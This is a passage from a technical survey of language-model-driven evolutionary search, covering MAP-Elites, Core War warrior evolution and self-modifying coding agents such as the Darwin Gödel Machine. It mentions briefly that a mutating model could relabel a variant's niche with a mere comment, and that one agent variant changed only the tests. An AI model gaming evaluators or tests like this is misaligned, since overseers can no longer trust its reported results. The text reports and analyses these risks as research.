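In the proofs about bit strings, random mutation has known probabilities. Every bit flips independently with the same chance, so any string can turn into any other in one step, however rarely, and the theorems use these probabilities to derive how long a search takes. A language model's probabilities come from its training data, and nobody can write them down. The model may make in one step a change that random mutation would almost never make, and it may almost never write something that a random operator would often produce. Proofs that MAP-Elites visits every cell in reasonable time therefore don't apply when a language model does the mutating, and the search could be faster or slower than they predict.

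A language model can also respond to a goal stated in its prompt. In most of these systems the prompt asks for an improved program, so the model applies the same notion of improvement to parents from every cell, and children from distant cells may start to look alike. The prompt can also include the descriptor and request a variant that would fill an empty cell. If another model assigns the descriptor by reading code and comments, the mutating model may be able to change a variant's cell just by adding a comment. Random mutation gives no reason to suspect this kind of relabelling, because it doesn't use the descriptor. The risk is lower when the program computes the descriptor by running the variant, for example to measure memory use, because the model then has to change the variant's behaviour to change its cell.

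The operator may also change during the search. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) describes a system that alternates between evolutionary search and training the model to prefer its higher-scoring outputs. According to the paper, such training can make outputs less diverse, so to limit this the system trains on high-scoring programs from all phases of the search, not just recent ones. Other systems change the operator without changing the model's weights. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a search that draws on several models, shifts its calls towards those whose edits have recently raised scores, and periodically adds a summary of successful strategies to the prompt. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) lists a group of newer systems that adapt their models, strategies or signals during a run.

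If the mutation operator changes during a run, an empty cell that was easy to reach early may be almost out of reach later, or the reverse. The changes also make the record harder to check, because an auditor who wants to repeat a mutation needs the parent, the version of the model that wrote the mutation, and the full prompt it was given, including any earlier programs and notes.

### Three hundred mutations without selection

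In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection to measure the mutation operator's biases. They asked a model to mutate a program, used the result as the next parent regardless of its quality, and repeated this 300 times. Without selection, any drift in the programs came from the operator.

The programs control an agent on a grid and are written in a small language with conditionals, loops, sequences, a few sensor tests and four actions. Gurkan and colleagues counted how many different programs and how many different *skeletons* each chain visited. A skeleton is a program with every action, direction, sensor test and logical operator replaced by the name of its category. Changing "turn left" to "turn right" makes a new program with the same skeleton, while wrapping the instruction in a loop makes a new skeleton.

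Their largest experiment used one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, for 150 chains in all. In 71% of the chains the model visited fewer than 100 different programs, and in 87% it visited fewer than 20 skeletons. The median chain visited about 10 skeletons. Most chains produced new forms for the first 50 to 100 steps and very few after that.

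For comparison, 150 chains of classical mutation from the same starting programs visited about 270 programs and 143 skeletons on average. The language therefore allows many new structures, and the model's chains weren't running out of programs to write.

But a few wordings kept the search moving. Gurkan and colleagues chose four of the 50 and ran each of them 30 times from the medium-sized starting program:

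| Instruction | Mean number of programs | Mean number of skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

The first of these matches classical mutation on both counts, with the same model and language. Repeated runs of each prompt gave similar results, so the difference is not due to chance.

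Requests for small changes can explain part of the convergence, but not most of it. The other three instructions ask for something minor, slight or small, and the model may simply have followed them, whereas classical mutation sometimes replaces most of the program. The 150 chains allow a rough check. By a count of the published list, 19 of the 50 wordings ask for a small, minor, slight, subtle or incremental change, which accounts for 57 chains. Even if all 57 each visited fewer than 20 skeletons, at least 73 of the remaining 93 chains must have done so too for the total to reach 87%. Gurkan and colleagues also found that wordings with similar meanings could give very different results, so it is hard to choose a good prompt without testing it.

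How widely a chain explores also depends on the model. The experiment covered seven configurations, two of which were reasoning versions of models also tested without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before the answer). Claude Sonnet 4 explored least, with as few as 6 programs, all sharing one skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning explored most, reaching 301 programs, counting the starting one, with no repeats. Those programs had 225 skeletons, well above the classical average. Both reasoning versions explored more than their plain counterparts, and models that explored under one prompt tended to explore under the others. Each combination of model and prompt had only one chain, so the extremes and the advantage of reasoning are more persuasive than the exact ranking.

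The chains that stopped exploring often fell into short cycles. In one chain, the model wrote a series of new programs and then alternated between two of them for most of the 300 steps. Under three of the four replicated prompts, the shortest cycle between programs was typically two steps long. Under two of the instructions, almost every skeleton cycle was a single step that left the skeleton unchanged. Even under the exploratory prompt, chains averaged 73 skeleton cycles, some more than 30 steps long.

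These results come from one small artificial language, which the models had probably seen little of in training. Gurkan and colleagues also looked only at program text, so they measured how diverse the programs were in structure but not in behaviour.

The absence of selection also limits what the chains can show about an archive. A chain has one parent at a time, so it can leave a two-program cycle only through an unlikely mutation. MAP-Elites draws each parent from all the occupied cells, so one elite that keeps producing the same child doesn't stop the others from producing something else. An archive would struggle to stay diverse if parents from many different cells all led to the same few templates, but the experiment didn't test for this directly. The starting program had only a modest effect on how many forms a chain visited, but that doesn't show that the chains ended up at the same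 templates.

### How uneven proposals limit coverage

A simplified calculation shows how much a preference for a few cells can cost. Suppose an archive has *K* cells and the operator makes *N* independent proposals, each of which lands in cell *c* with probability *p*₍c₎. The chance that every proposal misses the cell is (1 − *p*₍c₎)ᴺ, so the expected number of filled cells is

$$\sum_{c=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-p_c)^N\right].$$

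Dividing the expected number of occupied cells by *K*, the total number of cells, gives the expected archive coverage. If each proposal is equally likely to land in any of 100 cells, every *p* is 0.01. After 300 proposals, each cell has a 95% chance of being occupied, so the archive should fill about 95 cells on average.

If the operator instead puts 99% of its proposals in ten cells and spreads the other 1% evenly over the remaining 90, the ten will almost certainly fill. Each of the 90 expects only 0.033 proposals, so together they add about three filled cells, for a total of about 13. The operator would need roughly 26,000 proposals to fill 95 cells.

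For any given *N*, expected coverage is highest when all cells have equal chances. Extra probability makes less difference to a cell that is already likely to fill, so moving some from a favoured cell to a neglected one always raises expected coverage. A skewed operator can still go unnoticed in a large experiment. The Sodarace runs had about 590 evaluations per cell, enough to fill a map even if the operator favoured some cells fairly strongly, whereas a search that runs each coding agent on dozens of tasks may be limited to a few hundred evaluations in total.

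Adding models helps only if they concentrate their proposals on different cells. With four models making 75 proposals each, the expected number of distinct cells reached is still about 13 if they all favour the same ten cells, but rises to about 42 if each favours its own ten.

Real proposals are not independent, because each child depends on its parent. A search that starts from one program can usually reach only nearby cells at first, so early coverage may be lower than the formula predicts. Later, coverage may overtake the prediction, because newly filled cells supply parents from which the operator can reach more distant cells, a stepping-stone effect that the formula leaves out.

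### Core War and the Digital Red Queen

One test with selection uses Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write short programs called *warriors* in the assembly language Redcode. Two or more warriors run in a shared circular memory with 8,000 positions, and the last one running wins. Because the memory doesn't distinguish code from data, one warrior can crash another by writing an illegal instruction where the other will execute it. Some warriors scatter such instructions widely, some copy themselves, and others scan for an enemy before attacking.

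Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model to evolve warriors in rounds. In each round, a MAP-Elites search looked for a warrior that beat all the previous rounds' champions, and the best one it found joined the list of opponents. The search measured two features for its descriptor, the number of parallel threads a warrior started and how much of the memory it touched. A warrior earned quality for each time step it survived, and more when fewer others were alive to share the credit. Because the opponents changed, scores from different rounds are not comparable, so the rule that a cell's recorded quality never falls applies only within a round. The prompt to the model, GPT-4.1 mini, contained only the parent program, an instruction to improve it, and a manual for the programming language.

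Simply asking the model for a warrior produced programs that beat, on average, only 1.7% of 294 warriors written by people. Kumar and colleagues then ran a separate 1,000-step search against each of the 294. Together, the resulting warriors beat or tied 96.3% of them, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% on average. This large gap between group and individual performance came from giving each search a different target, not from the niches.

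A separate experiment tested the niches by merging all the cells into one, so that every new warrior competed with a single elite. Performance fell significantly, especially in later rounds. Both versions used the same operator, model and task, so this is direct evidence that an archive can still help when a language model writes the changes. But the single-cell version also has only one possible parent at any time, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of niches from the benefit of having more parents, which a plain population without niches would also provide. The experiment measured the quality of the best warriors but not their diversity.

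Kumar and colleagues ran the full procedure from 96 different starting warriors and compared the champions. Over the rounds, champions from different runs became more alike in how well they did against each human opponent, but their code stayed as varied as before. The researchers measured this variety using numerical summaries of the code's text, which another model produced. The convergence in behaviour was weak and showed up only in the statistics over many runs.

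This seems to conflict with Gurkan and colleagues' finding that the structure of the code converged, but the two experiments made different comparisons. Gurkan and colleagues counted skeletons within one chain, with no pressure to perform, while Kumar and colleagues compared the champions of separate runs that all faced the same kind of challenge. Gurkan and colleagues suggest that selection may sometimes hide structural convergence without preventing it, but neither experiment can settle whether it does.

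Averaged over 1,920 archives, warriors with many threads did best, presumably because an opponent has to stop every thread. Among warriors with few threads, those that spread through more of the memory did better. Kumar and colleagues treat these patterns only as a rough guide, because the scores come from different opponents. They also warn that the comments the model wrote in the evolved programs may be wrong.

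### Four models instead of one

In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) used the same game to test whether several models fill more of the map than one. Their system runs four searches in parallel, each with its own archive. After each round, every search sends its champion to the others, which add it to their list of opponents and also to their own archive if its cell there is empty.

Donaghy and Rastogi compared a single search with two kinds of four-search ensemble. One kind used the same model for all four searches, and the other used GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The single search made 250 model calls per round, and each ensemble made 248, or 62 per search. At the end, they merged each ensemble's four archives by keeping the best warrior in each cell.

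| | Archive coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One search, one model | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four searches, same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four searches, four models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Splitting the work among four copies of one model and letting them exchange champions did not raise coverage (middle row), but using different models did. Champions from other searches also landed in empty cells more often in the mixed ensemble (42% to 48% of the time, depending on the recipient's model) than in the same-model ones (9% to 35%). This fits the calculation above, in which extra models help when they tend to fill different cells.

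Dividing each QD-score by coverage gives the relative quality of an average filled cell, which is about 56% higher in the same-model ensemble than in the single search, and about 75% higher in the mixed one. Much of the gain in QD-score over a single search therefore seems to come from running four searches that exchange champions, and most of the gain in coverage from mixing the models. The quality comparison assumes that the scores are on the same scale. The ensembles had extra opponents from their peers, so the scores reflect different competitions unless Donaghy and Rastogi tested all the final warriors against one common set. The paper is also inconsistent about which ensemble had the higher QD-score: the caption of its graph puts the same-model ensemble first at the end, while the table and the abstract put the mixed one well ahead.

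Coverage is the stronger result because it depends less directly on the opponents. But it comes from only one game, and the table combines the four models into a single row, so it can't show whether the mixture covered more cells than the best of the four would have alone. On a separate measure, the share of human-written warriors that a champion beats or ties, the mixed ensemble had the highest average for all four models. Its advantage over the same-model ensemble ranged from 2.5 to 16 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was much smaller than the variation between runs.

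It is also somewhat unclear what the cells mean. Donaghy and Rastogi say they follow Kumar and colleagues, but they describe one of the two features as code length multiplied by lifespan, whereas Kumar and colleagues describe a count of threads. Donaghy and Rastogi also describe showing the model the parent's score and its position on the map, which is more than Kumar and colleagues report showing it. Readers would have to check the code to interpret a particular cell or judge whether the model was aiming for one.

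### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Changing the prompt has the strongest support relative to the resources it requires. Exploratory wording matched classical mutation, and a much larger study tested ordinary programming problems. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) asked 24 models to solve 1,000 competition problems 50 times each and compared the algorithms in the correct answers with those in human solutions. Their measure, the Vendi score, uses the similarity of each pair of solutions to estimate the effective number of different solutions in a set. It runs from 1, when all the solutions are the same, to the size of the set, when they have nothing in common.

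Human solutions scored 14.27 for diversity, while the most varied model's solutions scored 4.84. Raising the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choices are, helped a little but led weaker models to make more mistakes. Showing a model the solutions it had already written and asking for a different one worked best. With this method, Gemma 4 31B scored 8.83, and it reached about 70% of human diversity when equal numbers of solutions were compared.

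An archive could readily do the same thing, since it already holds the earlier variants. The test is limited for this purpose because Jangra and Muresan used a trained model to measure the similarity of C++ programs and did not run a search. Their result therefore concerns what a model can write when asked, not what survives selection.

They also tested mixing models, and the result was less encouraging than in Core War. Pooling plain answers from all 24 models scored 6.69, better than any single model without special prompting but worse than one model asked for different answers. Pooling three models that had each been asked for different answers scored 9.53, only slightly more than the best of them alone, for three times the computation. The models tended to use the same approaches, those most popular among human programmers. On familiar programming problems, different models therefore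 seem to fill many of the same cells. They may overlap less in Redcode, an obscure language, which would reconcile the two studies, but nobody has tested this. A coding agent's harness is mostly ordinary Python and English prompts, so the less encouraging result is a reasonable guide to what mixing models would do there.

Two other studies support mixing models for performance. Lange and colleagues compared a single small model, GPT-5-nano, with a set of several models on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. The set did better, and improved further when the search favoured models whose edits had been succeeding. Some of this improvement may come from adding stronger models to a weak one, and the experiment measured only the score. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) covers ten models and finds that together they could solve up to 83% more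 problems than the best single model. How much of that potential gain a system achieved depended on how it chose among the answers. Choosing the answer most models agreed on lost part of it, because correct answers that few models produced were often outvoted.

The evidence for reasoning models is promising but limited, because it comes from one experiment with two pairs of models and one chain for each prompt. Gurkan and colleagues, who ran the experiment, leave open whether the extra exploration comes from the additional computation or from another difference between the models. If the effect holds up, it would help most current systems without extra design effort, since many already use reasoning models.

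Novelty filters reject children that are too similar to existing variants before the search tests them. In the system that Lange and colleagues built, the filter turns each new piece of code into a list of numbers that summarises its text, then compares that list with those of earlier pieces. If the similarity exceeds 0.95, it asks a language model whether the difference is meaningful. On circle packing, filtering by similarity clearly improved the score, and the language model's check added little. Lange and colleagues didn't measure whether the filter made the surviving programs behave more differently from one another. On a set of programming contests, where the search began from strong existing solutions, they noticed that the search's changes tended to stay close to the original algorithm.

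This kind of filter can also let the archive grow without making it much more diverse. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, a language model is used to compare each new entry with its nearest neighbours and filter out those that aren't novel enough. The archive kept growing throughout the search, but the average distance between its entries hardly changed after about the first 100 evaluations. *QD-Rec* suggests this is likely because the new entries differed from their neighbours but lay within the region the archive already covered.

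## Controlled comparisons of self-modifying agents with and without an archive

Unlike a Core War program, a coding agent can help write its successors, because its harness is ordinary code, which it is built to edit. An edit that makes the agent a better programmer may therefore also make it a better mutation operator. The best-known systems that use this keep a lineage archive with no niches, and the experiments on them mainly test whether keeping any old variants helps.

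### The Darwin Gödel Machine step by step

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, start from a single, deliberately simple agent. It consists of a frozen language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a small Python codebase that gives the model two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The agent can change anything in this codebase, including its prompts, tools and workflow. It cannot change the model's weights or the code that runs the search. Each iteration has five steps:

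1. The search picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, along with the hidden tests for that task. It proposes one general improvement and describes it as if to a software engineer.
3. The parent makes the change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The search tests the child on 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. On the main benchmark, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to another 140.
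5. If the child runs and can still edit a codebase, it joins the archive, whatever its score. Otherwise the search discards it.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains problems that users reported in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains shorter exercises in several programming languages.

The fifth step makes this a lineage archive. A child never competes with another variant for a place, and the search has no descriptor and no cells. The paper describes keeping agents that are "interestingly new", but the admission test checks only that an agent works, so two identical working agents would both get in.

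An auditor can learn more from the archive than from a finished MAP-Elites grid, because the archive keeps every working variant with its parent, edit and scores. It leaves out the failures, though, and on SWE-bench only 51.3% of the children could still edit code.

### How it chooses parents

Let *s* be the share of tasks an agent solves, and *c* the number of its children that can still edit code. The chance that the search picks the agent as a parent is proportional to

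$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(s-0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from nearly 0 to nearly 1 and equals 0.5 when *s* is 0.5. The second factor shrinks as the agent has more working children. An agent that scores 0.5 and has nine working children has a weight of 0.5 × 1/10 = 0.05. An agent that scores 0.2 and has no working children has a weight of about 0.047, so the search is almost as likely to pick it as a parent. Before the stronger agent had any children, the search was about ten times as likely to pick it as the weaker one.

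The second factor stops the search from using all its edits on one agent, but it counts only each parent's working children, not how differently the agents behave. A search could spread its edits evenly over 40 agents that all behave the same way. A parent also loses no weight for edits that break the agent.

### Results and ablations

The best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The Polyglot search scored its agents on only 50 tasks, where the best agent reached 38.0%. The starting agent did about equally well on those 50 tasks (14.0%) and the full set, so the best agent's 7-point drop on the full set probably comes from luck and from fitting those 50 tasks. The SWE-bench tasks are also narrow, since about three-quarters of the 200 come from one project, the web framework Django.

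Many of the successful edits were ones a programmer might have made, such as letting the agent view part of a file, replace a single string instead of a whole file, or try again after producing an empty patch (a proposed fix that changes nothing). Some also helped other models. The harness that evolved on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The Polyglot harness, which had evolved with o3-mini solving the tasks, raised the scores of two Claude models by just over one percentage point each.

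Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the method, a kind of test known as an *ablation*:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps the archive, but the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive hardly improved on SWE-bench and did not improve at all on Polyglot. But this version is weaker than an ordinary single-winner search, because it accepts any child that works, even a worse one, and can never return to an earlier agent. A bad edit therefore affects every later agent. The second row is closer to a single-winner search, because only the best agent becomes a parent.

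Comparing the rows separates two benefits of the archive. On SWE-bench, the full method scores 27 points higher than the version without an archive. Being able to return to the best agent accounts for 16.7 of those points, and also editing weaker agents accounts for the other 10.3. On Polyglot, the split is 16 points and 8. The smaller gain is the main evidence that an archive is useful as a store of stepping stones. The family tree gives some further support, since two agents in the best SWE-bench agent's line of descent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents. But the scores are so noisy that these two agents may only have had unlucky tests.

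Few runs support these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full method on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Each ablation has a single score per benchmark. On Polyglot, the version without an archive scored so low that chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap between the full method and the version that always edits the best agent is only four tasks out of 50, and nobody knows how much that version's score varies between runs.

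The experiment is expensive to repeat. One run of the full method on SWE-bench takes about two weeks and costs about $22,000, while a run without the archive or with the fixed editor costs about $10,000. Running the full method and the version without the archive three times each would cost nearly $100,000. Because the full method costs more than twice as much as either ablation, some of its lead may come from the extra spending.

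These experiments all test the value of keeping ancestors, but none isolates the effect of dividing the archive into niches. Testing that would require two searches with the same starting agent, editor and budget, only one of which divides its archive this way.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that programs well will also produce good descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wenyi Wang and colleagues report a mismatch between an agent's programming ability and the quality of its descendants. They judge an agent by its *clade*, the biological term for an individual and all its descendants.

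Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out the rule before building on it. The search adds up the successes, *n*ₛ, and failures, *n*բ, from every task run in an agent's clade, then draws a random number from the distribution

$$\text{Beta}\big(\kappa(1+n_s),\ \kappa(1+n_f)\big).$$

The draws centre near the clade's success rate and vary less as evidence grows, and κ controls their spread. The search edits the agent with the highest draw, a technique called Thompson sampling. It also repeatedly chooses between testing an existing agent on another task and making a new agent, so it can stop testing a weak agent early.

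Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its children solve 16 of 60, while agent B solves 9 of 20 and its children solve 33 of 60. A itself scores higher than B. But B's clade (B and its children) has solved 42 of 80 tasks and A's only 28 of 80, so the search will nearly always prefer B.

The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this clade measure would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's original Gödel Machine. A real search only has an estimate, often from a few dozen task runs. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the method scored 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 50.0%, but the two experiments used different models and numbers of tasks, so the scores can't show which selection rule is better.

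Choosing parents by their descendants' performance could increase or reduce diversity. A weak agent with strong descendants can remain a parent, which is consistent with the stepping-stone argument. But once one family does well, every ancestor in it becomes more likely to be selected, and the search may concentrate on a single branch. The rule also helps auditors, because the search must store who descends from whom to compute a clade's record.

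### Sharing evidence between branches

In both machines, an edit draws only on the parent's own failures, so a discovery in one branch can't help another. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) therefore picks two parents at a time and pools their past edits, task logs and results. Each parent studies the pool and then edits its own code. As before, every child that works joins the archive.

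Their rule for choosing parents does measure behaviour. It multiplies an agent's score by the square root of its novelty, which, as in novelty search, is its average distance from its four nearest neighbours in the archive. Two agents are close if they solve mostly the same tasks. If each solves 25 tasks and they have 20 in common, the distance between them is 1 − 20/25 = 0.2. An agent that solves 40% of tasks with a novelty of 0.3 has a weighted score of about 0.22, so it ranks above one that solves 60% with a novelty of 0.1, which has about 0.19.

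Novelty affects only which agents become parents, and the archive still has no cells. Luck also inflates novelty, as it does any comparison of solved tasks.

Weng and colleagues compared Group-Evolving Agents with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which produced the same number of agents and used the same models on the same schedule. Group-Evolving Agents scored 71.0% on SWE-bench and 88.3% on Polyglot, while the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 56.7% and 68.3%. Both searches switched to a stronger model partway through, so changes to the harness don't account for all of the improvement since the start. The two methods also choose parents differently, so the gap between their scores can't be attributed to sharing alone.

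Liu and colleagues kept the clade rule for choosing agents but changed which runs the editor works from. An edit can still draw on one failed run, but it can also draw on one agent's runs of two tasks, or on runs of the same task by two agents from different branches. In the last case, the agent that failed reads the other's log and adapts what worked to its own code.

They use a simple model to explain why this might help. An agent has many components, each either sound or faulty, and it fails a task if any component the task needs is faulty. Suppose a failed task needs eight components and two are faulty. An editor that picks one of the eight at random has a 25% chance of finding a fault. If another agent's success rules out four of the sound components, the chance rises to 50%. The proof assumes that comparisons never mislead the editor. In simulations where comparison made edits no more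 accurate, the advantage disappeared.

In the real experiment, the Mendel and Huxley machines each had 200 task runs and 24 edits, and both started from the same agent:

| | Start | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (60 tasks) | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

The starting agent here already outscored the best agent from the 2025 Darwin Gödel Machine, largely because it ran on a newer model. Scores are therefore comparable only within one experiment. On SWE-bench, the two methods differ by three tasks.

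The ablations make the large Polyglot gap harder to interpret. The score was 74.6% without comparisons between branches and 79.7% without comparisons between tasks. Both versions did about as well as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes neither kind of comparison. Perhaps the two kinds work only in combination, or perhaps the run that reached 93.2% was lucky. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that expense limited the number of independent runs they could report.

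Sharing also makes ancestry harder to record. When the Mendel Gödel Machine compares two branches, it attaches the child to only one of them, even if the idea came from the other. In Group-Evolving Agents, each child in effect has two parents.

### Reading the whole population

*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how many more tasks a population of agents solves together than its best agent solves alone. In one run of Group-Evolving Agents, the difference was 9 of 60 tasks, or 15 percentage points.

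Their own method, Population-Centered Evolution, is meant to close this gap. Before an edit, a separate agent studies how all the variants so far handled one task. Its report contains a count of the outcomes (computed by an ordinary program), a pattern described in at most 60 words, and up to three files worth checking. The editor then checks the report's suggestion against the parent's own code and logs.

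Of the 17 variants recorded on one Django task, six had solved it, ten had submitted an empty patch, and one had changed only the tests. Earlier edits that allowed more retries had not reliably prevented empty patches. This evidence led the editor to the code that ends an attempt, which never checked whether a patch existed. The child added that check and a limited number of repair attempts. An editor that saw only one parent's log had instead proposed more instructions about verifying the answer.

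The best-controlled comparison of two archive methods is between Population-Centered Evolution and Group-Evolving Agents. Both searches used the same models, starting harness, rule for choosing parents and diagnosis prompt. Population-Centered Evolution solved 72.1% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, 3.2 percentage points more than Group-Evolving Agents, and 96.7% of 225 Polyglot tasks, 5.9 points more. It also used 36% fewer tokens on SWE-bench and 59% fewer on Polyglot, mainly because its agents finished tasks in fewer steps.

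Those totals come from one agent per method, but Yan and colleagues ran each search twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot. On both benchmarks, the worst run of the new method found a higher-scoring agent than the best run of the old one. On SWE-bench tasks the searches had not used, the new method's agent solved 102 of 140 and the old method's solved 98, a difference that could easily be chance. On unused Polyglot tasks, the new method's agent solved 160 of 165 and the old method's solved 149, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

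Further tests on Polyglot suggest that comparing variants matters more than the amount of information. A version with an extra analysis step that read only the parents' records reached 91.7%, and one that gave the editor a separate summary of each variant reached 93.3%. Versions that compared the variants reached 98.3% to 100%, although most of these variations were run only once.

The 9-task gap may partly reflect useful diversity, with different variants having skills that no single agent combined, but some of it must be luck. Repeated runs of one agent help to show how much. Yan and colleagues ran the best agent from Group-Evolving Agents five times on Polyglot, and it averaged 92.0% but solved every task at least once. Five runs of one agent therefore solved as many tasks as the whole population, so the Polyglot gap need not reflect any difference between variants. The paper does not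 give the equivalent figure for SWE-bench, so some of the gap there may reflect real diversity.

The new method did not need much diversity either, and Yan and colleagues conclude that it "does not rely on a diverse population". It left population task coverage on SWE-bench almost unchanged (85.0% against 84.2%) and narrowed the average gap from 14.2 points to 10.0 by producing better leading agents. In two of the three Polyglot runs, one early agent was a parent of nearly every later child. The largest single improvements, of 17 to 19 tasks, came from parents that scored below the median.

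The unused information was mostly about repeated attempts at the same task. In the Django example, the useful clue was that ten variants had failed in the same way. Because that clue is a similarity between variants, it is a stronger argument for keeping complete records than for keeping varied parents. Auditors also benefit, because the system saves the logs of every child it tests, including those that don't qualify for the archive.

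### Improving one agent without an archive

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Explore-then-Integrate, that keeps one current agent and uses neither an archive nor task scores. In each round, the language model reads the agent's code, proposes seven improvements, and implements each in a separate copy of the agent. Automatic checks reject copies that don't run or that change forbidden files. The model compares the remaining versions, selects the changes that fit together, and rewrites them as a single edit. If the resulting agent passes stricter checks, it replaces the current one.

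The paper compares this with the Darwin and Huxley machines, using the same starting agent and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two archive methods evolved on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which is similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder. The other two benchmarks were used only for testing afterwards. The last two rows of the table are ablations.

| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Runs |
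|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 3 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 3 |
| Explore-then-Integrate | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 3 |
| One new version per round | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 1 |
| Seven versions per round, keeping the highest scorer | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% | 1 |

The SWE-bench Pro column favors the archive methods, because they used those 60 tasks to decide which agents to develop, while Explore-then-Integrate received no scores on them. In the next two columns, which are fairer, the archive methods scored within about a point of the starting agent. An archive evidently doesn't stop a search from overfitting to a small set of tasks.

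The amount of searching also differed. The paper's figures for speed and running time imply about 25 attempted edits per run for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 59 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 80 for Explore-then-Integrate. An archive of at most about 25 variants has had little time to become useful, and the original Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 variants. But the archive methods spent more money, about $45 and $30 per run compared with $8 for Explore-then-Integrate, because running agents on tasks is expensive. The results show that a search can do well cheaply without an archive. They don't show what adding an archive to Explore-then-Integrate would do, because the methods differ in too many other ways.

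The two ablations come closer to isolating the archive's effect. A single-winner search, which kept the highest scorer of seven new versions, beat both archive methods on the tasks it evolved on. This result comes from only one run, and a full round needed 210 task runs, so four rounds would have used more than the roughly 800 that each archive method had in total.

Making one new version per round is close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablation without an archive, because both build on the latest working version. In 2025, that approach raised the SWE-bench score by only 3 points. Here it gained 21.7 points on a harder benchmark but nothing on the other two. One likely reason for the larger gain is that newer models break the agent less often. In the 2025 ablation, only 32.5% of new versions could still edit code. In one run of Explore-then-Integrate, 41 of 48 new versions passed the checks,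 and six of the seven rejections were false alarms. The two papers' checks measure different things, and one version that passed later solved only 3.3% of tasks, but the difference in pass rates is large. If much of an archive's value comes from recovering from bad edits, that value will shrink as the edits improve. A chain of edits still needs some protection, because without the automatic checks Explore-then-Integrate averaged 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly below its starting score.

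Explore-then-Integrate uses diversity only within a round. Reducing the proposals per round from seven to three lowered its average over the three benchmarks from 76.1% to 70.5%. Once a round ends, the alternatives can't become parents, and the search can't return to an earlier agent. In one run, the current agent's score fell twice on the way from 60.0% to 86.7%, and the search had no way to detect the drops. Ren and colleagues suggest adding an archive to preserve alternative paths.

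An auditor can test each proposal's effect on its own, because each first exists as a separate edit to the same parent. The reason for keeping a change is harder to check, because a model judges the code with no score to support its judgement. The final rewriting also obscures where each change came from. Ren and colleagues had to go through the patches and logs by hand to establish that, in one run, the main ideas of 25 out of 41 eligible proposals had survived.

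## Experiments with archives divided into niches

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors, every working agent joins one undivided archive. *HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies MAP-Elites to self-modification, dividing its archive into one cell for each combination of edit type and failure type.

### A grid of edits and failures

The descriptor records where an edit acts (the prompt, the knowledge supplied to the model, the runtime code that controls it, or the configuration) and which failure it targets. A language model infers the failures from logs, and the list can grow during the search, so the archive can gain kinds of cell that nobody planned. A common failure is "thinking-runaway", in which the model uses up its reasoning budget and returns an empty turn. Runtime code that switches off extended thinking after such a turn belongs in the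 cell for runtime edits that target thinking-runaway.

The model that performs the tasks, Qwen3.6-27B, stays frozen, and Claude Opus 4.8 writes the edits. Each round has four steps:

1. The search picks as the parent whichever harness has the highest score on the training tasks, out of the original and all the elites.
2. The editor reads the logs of the parent's attempts and the whole archive, then writes a batch of children. A child contains either a new mechanism or a combination of mechanisms from different cells.
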